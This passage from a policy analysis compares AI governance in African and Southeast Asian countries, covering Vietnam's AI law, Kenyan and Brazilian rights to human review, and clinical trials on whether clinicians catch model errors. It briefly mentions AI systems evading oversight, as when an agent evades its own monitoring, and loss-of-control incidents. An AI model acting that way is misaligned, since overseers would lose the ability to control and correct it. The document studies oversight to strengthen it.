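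The reply is particularly strong for loss of control. The Bletchley and Seoul texts give most of the work to the companies that build frontier models and the governments that host them. Kenya has no such company, so it took on almost no obligation by agreeing that developers should prevent their models from evading oversight. A promise to review every automated refusal of a benefit would have cost the Kenyan treasury money. By this reasoning, governments without such companies should readily sign international statements about uncontrollable AI but be careful about committing to oversight at home.

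The three regional frameworks, like the text signed in Seoul, are non-binding. A sentence on systems that evade oversight would have committed governments to no more in the AU's strategy than it did in Seoul, so fear of commitment cannot explain its absence. Nor can signatories easily say that they were unaware of the danger. Their signatures are weak evidence that they give loss of control any priority, but fairly good evidence that they know about it and do not object to naming it. Haste, a different ministry or a different purpose is therefore a better explanation for the omissions than hostility to the subject.

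Stronger evidence would come from choices that demand something of the signatories, such as whether they try to add the summit wording to their own regional texts. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa and Sierra Leone could propose it in the AU's 2027 review, and Singapore could ask ASEAN's digital ministers to move loss of control from "future consideration" into present policy. If they tried and their neighbours refused, the regional priority would be real, but if nobody tried, the summit signatures would look like courtesy to the host.

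Funding would be even more convincing. A government that pays even three or four people to test models or investigate incidents involving AI agents has decided that the subject deserves part of a small budget. The hardest test would come if the institution proposed in September were created and asked its members to delay a useful foreign model until evaluators had finished testing it. A health ministry that wanted the model for its clinics would object, and the cabinet would have to decide whether to accept the delay.

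Earlier versions of the AU's strategy, or comments that governments sent to its drafters between April and July 2024, could show whether anyone proposed a passage on loss of control and who removed it. If a delegation removed it to protect investment or national discretion, that would directly support the charge that development and sovereignty came first. If no delegation ever raised the issue, a better explanation would be that nobody involved was responsible for considering it.

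## Whether governments can oversee AI systems made abroad

Most countries covered by the three frameworks have no company that builds advanced AI, so the systems their officials supervise will mostly depend on foreign models. A clinic in Nairobi or a bank in Hanoi can still check what such a model produces and stop using it without its government's help. Usually only the developer can fix the model or withdraw it for all users. National control therefore matters most when someone has to make a foreign developer act, and much less for the daily work of reading and rejecting outputs.

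### What a deployer can do with someone else's model

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to look for mistakes in clinicians' notes during visits. The tool uses GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before they continue. They still make every decision themselves.

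Penda controls almost everything around the model. Its staff wrote the instructions, which include a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, and decided how serious a problem must be to trigger a red alert. For more than 8,000 model calls a day, they can see the model's inputs and outputs and what the clinician finally wrote. They also built a shadow mode, in which the model reviews visits but clinicians never see its alerts. Any deployer could use this mode to test a foreign system on local cases before it affects anybody.

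Penda cannot change GPT-4o itself. If OpenAI altered the model and its advice became worse for Kenyan patients, Penda could rewrite its instructions to the model, complain or switch to another supplier. Switching is realistic because Penda designed the software to work with any general model. The ability to change supplier is a large part of national control.

The division of powers depends on how the developer supplies the model. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and the deployer sends it requests over the internet. With a downloadable model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy.

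| Action | Deployer of a hosted model | Deployer of a downloaded model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check or reject an output | Yes | Yes | Rarely, since it does not handle the case |
| Stop local use | Yes | Yes | Only for a hosted model |
| Keep an old version after an update | Only while the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the model's internal workings | No | Yes, with skilled staff | Yes |
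| Retrain the model | Only through services the developer offers | Yes, with data and computing power | Yes |
| Withdraw it from every user | No | No | Yes if hosted, no for copies already downloaded |

A downloaded copy would have prevented the benefit ministry's problem in the earlier example, because no company abroad could have updated the model overnight, though the ministry would have had to find and repair faults itself. Publishing weights gives each country more control over its own systems, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies, and nobody can stop the model everywhere. Abungu and colleagues, who worry about people modifying freely released models, see this as a serious loss. Even with the weights, nobody can yet reliably predict how a large model will behave in a new situation.

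The best-known regional attempt to use this route is SEA-LION, a family of downloadable models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme. A Thai hospital can run one on its own machines, and a Thai university can test it without asking permission. AI Singapore trained the earliest models itself, but later versions adapt models trained by companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. Adapting a model can improve its Thai without removing faults from its original training. For officials in other countries, such as Laos, SEA-LION is still a foreign model, although they can keep a copy of its weights.

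Regional models do little for decision oversight, since a ministry can leave its own model as unsupervised as a rented one.

Deployers of hosted models can obtain some of the missing powers by contract. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) recommends asking suppliers for advance notice of updates, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspectors and a right to suspend use. Banks, hospitals and ministries should also have the supplier's account of where the model fails and how the supplier tested it, along with results from their own tests on local customers. If a supplier refuses to disclose this, the institution should test more, use the model for fewer tasks or reject it.

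Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, already works roughly this way. It reviewed how selected banks managed AI in 2024 and published good practices. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but its inspectors can ask what the bank tested and supervise weak performers more closely. Banks take the practices seriously because they need its licence. A small hospital in Laos has no such regulator to support it and would probably have to accept a foreign company's standard terms.

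### Electricity, staff and money

Many governments would struggle to use even the powers they have. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 African Union policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024 and collected the organisation's own figures on electricity and internet access. About 590 million Africans lack electricity, and some 37% of people on the continent use the internet, against 67% worldwide. According to a 2020 report, nearly 300 million live more than 50 kilometres from a fibre or cable broadband connection. The electricity figures are inconsistent, as one quoted passage puts access at just over 40% of the population, but 590 million people without power would leave roughly 60% of the continent's 1.5 billion or so with it.

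A ministry in the capital can score rural households that have poor internet connections, but those households will find it harder to learn that they have been scored. If the AU's proposed public registers exist only online, most Africans will not see them, and the poorest claimants are probably the least likely to. A paper notice with a telephone number would help more people than a better website.

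Limited computing power restricts which models governments can choose. Africa has so few large data centres that a government may have to rent foreign computers to run a large model it has downloaded. Supervisors also lack capacity. Many national human rights institutions have overdue reports and are unlikely to inspect an AI system soon.

Turobov argues that the AU treats its lack of capacity as a reason to act, using policy to attract money and build institutions. That is a fair defence of writing a strategy early. But a strategy alone does not enable a government to inspect AI systems, and Turobov also asks whether the institutions that could enforce and fund these plans will follow.

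In Southeast Asia, the better-documented problem is cost. Fong (2024) points out in *From Paper to Practice* that following the ASEAN Guide may require technical, risk management and compliance teams. Large organisations generally pay more for compliance in total, but the smallest pay the most per employee because they cannot spread the cost across many people and often have to hire consultants. For example, using invented figures, if one assessment cost $20,000, a company with 1,000 employees would pay $20 per employee, while a company with ten would pay $2,000.

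The small company might simply ignore a voluntary guide. It might also buy a product from a large foreign supplier that can afford the paperwork, which would make the country more dependent on imports. Here oversight and national control conflict, and a subsidy is the obvious remedy.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda's clinics in which using GPT-4o cost only four US cents per patient. That figure excludes the cost of what made the tool workable: electronic records since 2017, a team that audits clinical quality, and managers with time to coach staff. Penda has more of this capacity than many public bodies, and its example shows that national averages are a poor guide to what a particular institution can manage.

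### Vietnam's law

Under voluntary texts, each deployer decides how much of this work to do. Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Law on Artificial Intelligence* on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. It applies to both foreign and local organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam, but not to AI used only for defence, security or cryptography.

Article 4 requires that people remain able to control and intervene in "all decisions and behaviors" of AI systems. None of the three regional frameworks goes this far. Article 7 prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human supervision. This prohibition is easier to apply to a company that removes a stop function to save time than to an AI agent that evades its own monitoring. The law binds people and organisations, so in the agent's case officials would have to show that one of them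 had failed in its duties.

For high-risk systems, the law divides duties between the provider and the deployer, much as the table above does. The provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, must design it so that people can supervise it and intervene. The deployer must preserve that ability during use. A government decree adds detail from 1 May 2026. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, the provider must tell the deployer about safe operating conditions and known risks, and the deployer must monitor the system for deviations and keep its own arrangements for human intervention.

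The power to stop a system is just as explicit. After a serious incident, developers and providers must urgently repair, suspend or recall the system, while deployers and users must record and report the incident. State authorities can "request" suspension, recall or a new evaluation. "Request" probably translates *yêu cầu*, which can also mean "demand", so this power may be stronger than the English word suggests. Authorities can also suspend a system if its provider classified it dishonestly.

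#### Who holds the evidence

Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation and operating logs and give them to the authorities when an inspection requires them. Their explanations do not have to include source code, detailed algorithms or weights. During inspections, Article 28 also requires organisations to hand over training data. This may achieve little when a Vietnamese company builds a product on a foreign model, because the company will never have seen the model's training data. For the classification file that providers prepare before launch, the decree requires only information that the provider can lawfully access and control, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

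The most important evidence may therefore stay abroad. The law partly makes up for this by requiring the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate victims for damage the system causes, even if everyone followed the rules. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if an agreement between them allows it. A patient can sue a hospital in Da Nang far more easily than a company in California, and the hospital has a strong reason to negotiate a contract that allows this recovery. But the rule is hard on small deployers, who become liable for faults they have no means of finding.

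Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country. If a system needs outside certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Tilleke & Gibbins found the decree unclear on how the stricter requirement applies to cross-border services.

#### Which systems count as high-risk

The Vietnamese prime minister's list of high-risk AI systems took effect on 15 August 2026. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 of them: 31 in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in judicial proceedings.

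Several entries on the list depend on whether a person approves what the system does. Credit-scoring AI is listed if it grants loans without independent approval by a credit officer, and surgical robots are listed if they treat patients without staff confirming each relevant change. These criteria address the right danger, but they also reward token review. A bank could take its lending system off the list by having an officer approve every decision, even at sixty an hour, as in the earlier loan example. The list would be safer if its criteria included how much time and information the officer has.

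Social benefits are not among the six sectors, so the benefit ministry's screening model might not count as high-risk in Vietnam. Article 27 would still help the household, because it makes officials responsible for reviewing the results AI systems give them and requires agencies to publish an impact assessment, covering human supervision, for systems that significantly affect human rights or social justice. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* reports that, on the day the law took effect, Vietnam's science minister said humans must retain ultimate responsibility in critical social matters.

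#### Incidents, sovereignty and delay

Vietnam may also have a binding rule on loss of control. Providers or deployers must send a first report on "emergency or loss of control incidents" within 72 hours, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. They have five working days to report other serious incidents. Tilleke & Gibbins describe the 72-hour group as "urgent", so "loss of control" may mean only an incident that operators cannot contain. The duty covers only events with grave consequences, such as a death, major property damage or a severe disruption of public services. A false police tip like the one in Philadelphia would probably not qualify, although it is the kind of early warning a regulator would want.

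Vietnam's AI law devotes a chapter to national control. The state will build computing infrastructure and language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure to ensure "controllability". Local servers would help officials preserve logs and shut down a faulty system. But "controllability" here means control by the state, and citizens may gain nothing from it. According to Viet An Law, AI systems that serve the internal work of Party, political, defence and security agencies need not appear on the public portal. In those agencies, national control could easily replace oversight, because the state would own the system and decide who may examine it.

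Most of the law has also yet to take effect. Systems already in use in healthcare, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and other existing systems have until 1 March 2027, although authorities can suspend an existing system sooner if it risks serious damage. According to Kashyap, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month moratorium two days before the law began. The online portal for classifications and incident reports had not opened by 5 June 2026. Vietnam's deadlines still fall before December 2027, when the EU's postponed high-risk rules begin to apply, which is some evidence against the idea that poorer countries put development first.

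The law also supports development. It sets up a national AI fund and offers small companies help with assessment costs, free self-assessment tools and vouchers for computing power. Fong calls for this subsidy in an analysis of compliance costs.

### Brazil, Kenya and the word "solely"

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338, a general AI law, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee on it in 2025. The Senate's version would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it, taking account of the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Its penalties include suspending a system's development, supply or operation. The right to human review would change current law, since Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated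 processing but has not required a human to do the review since 2019.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is binding and gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. They can ask the organisation to reconsider such a decision or make a new one that does not rely on automation alone. The Act has few provisions on the AI model itself, but it applies to whoever makes the decision, which is often more useful when the developer is abroad.

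The word "solely" creates the same loophole as Vietnam's list. If a caseworker clicks to confirm every score, the ministry can argue that a person took part and that the right does not apply. A court could examine whether the caseworker had actually reviewed the score, but the claimant would first need to know how little time the caseworker had spent on it.

AI law is less advanced elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Kashyap reports that Malaysia's digital minister expects to introduce an AI governance bill early in 2027, and that two Indonesian presidential regulations were awaiting signature in September 2026. Existing consumer, data protection and licensing laws apply in the meantime.

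### Whether people catch the errors

A legal right to human review is worth little if reviewers do not notice the model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran from June to August 2025 to test whether doctors notice such mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

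Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

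The averages include the three cases in which nobody got bad advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, bad advice must have lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. That is a large effect, and these doctors were better prepared than most caseworkers will be.

The trial was small and used written cases. Half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, which could have made the doctors more suspicious or more confused than they would be at work. Every group had ChatGPT, so the results do not show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors working alone. Still, training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough protection in this trial.

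At Penda, the AI system checks the clinician, not the other way around. In the 2025 study, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain this difference.

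OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. The raters judged what clinicians wrote down, so some of the improvement may be in the notes. The study took place in one private network of city clinics with unusually good records.

Agweyu and colleagues ran a stricter test of the tool between April and July 2025, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group's written notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better. The researchers found no sign of harm from the tool, but the trial was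 too small to detect rare harms.

The most revealing part for human oversight is a review of 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. An expert panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 284 cases. At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned neutral or poor advice, so at least 634 concerned good advice.

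The Pakistani doctors relied too much on bad AI advice, while the Kenyan clinicians gave too little weight to advice that was good. Some of the Kenyan disagreement may be the panel's mistake, because the clinicians had seen the patient and the panel had only the records. Both groups had the final say, as most rules on human oversight require. Giving a person the final say does not by itself produce good decisions, so a regulator that checks only whether someone had it will learn very little about whether the oversight works.

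Better management can change how people respond to alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who saw the red alerts corrected only slightly more problems than those who did not. Penda then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. After that, clinicians began to act on more alerts.

This method is also risky because Penda measured success by how often the model's final signal was still red. Staff who want a good ranking have a reason to clear a red signal even when the model is wrong, as it was in about one alert in 25. A safer measure would include planted errors, as in the Pakistani trial, and give clinicians credit for rejecting them. Banks and ministries could test their reviewers the same way, using false cases that affect nobody. This would cost little and let a regulator check directly whether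 human review works.

### What would settle the question

Governments in these regions have already halted some activities of foreign technology companies. In August 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin's collection of biometric data. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and lifted the ban in late August after the company agreed to changes. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people.

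These cases support the claim that some oversight requires national control. A government that could not block a service or threaten a company's business would have had little to bargain with. But the cases involved obvious misuse or disputed data, which officials could see from outside. None of the three governments had to uncover a system's bad decisions about loans or benefits, and blocking a chatbot is much easier than suspending software that pays people's allowances.

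The most useful evidence would therefore be a record of a regulator finding a hidden fault in a system a local institution was using, suspending the system and getting the foreign developer to fix it. Vietnam should produce some relevant records, because its law requires authorities to publish inspection conclusions and penalty decisions. By the end of 2027, those records could show how many serious incidents providers and deployers reported, how many systems the authorities suspended and whether foreign companies responded through their contact points. Many incidents in a year without any suspensions would suggest that the power to suspend systems has little practical effect. It would be harder to interpret a year with no reported incidents, since that could also mean that nobody was checking for them.

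The records should also show what happened to people while a system was off. A ministry can realistically use its power to suspend a screening model if caseworkers can pay claims by hand the next day. But if payments stop for a month, officials will hesitate to suspend the model again, even with a clear legal right to do so and a cooperative supplier.
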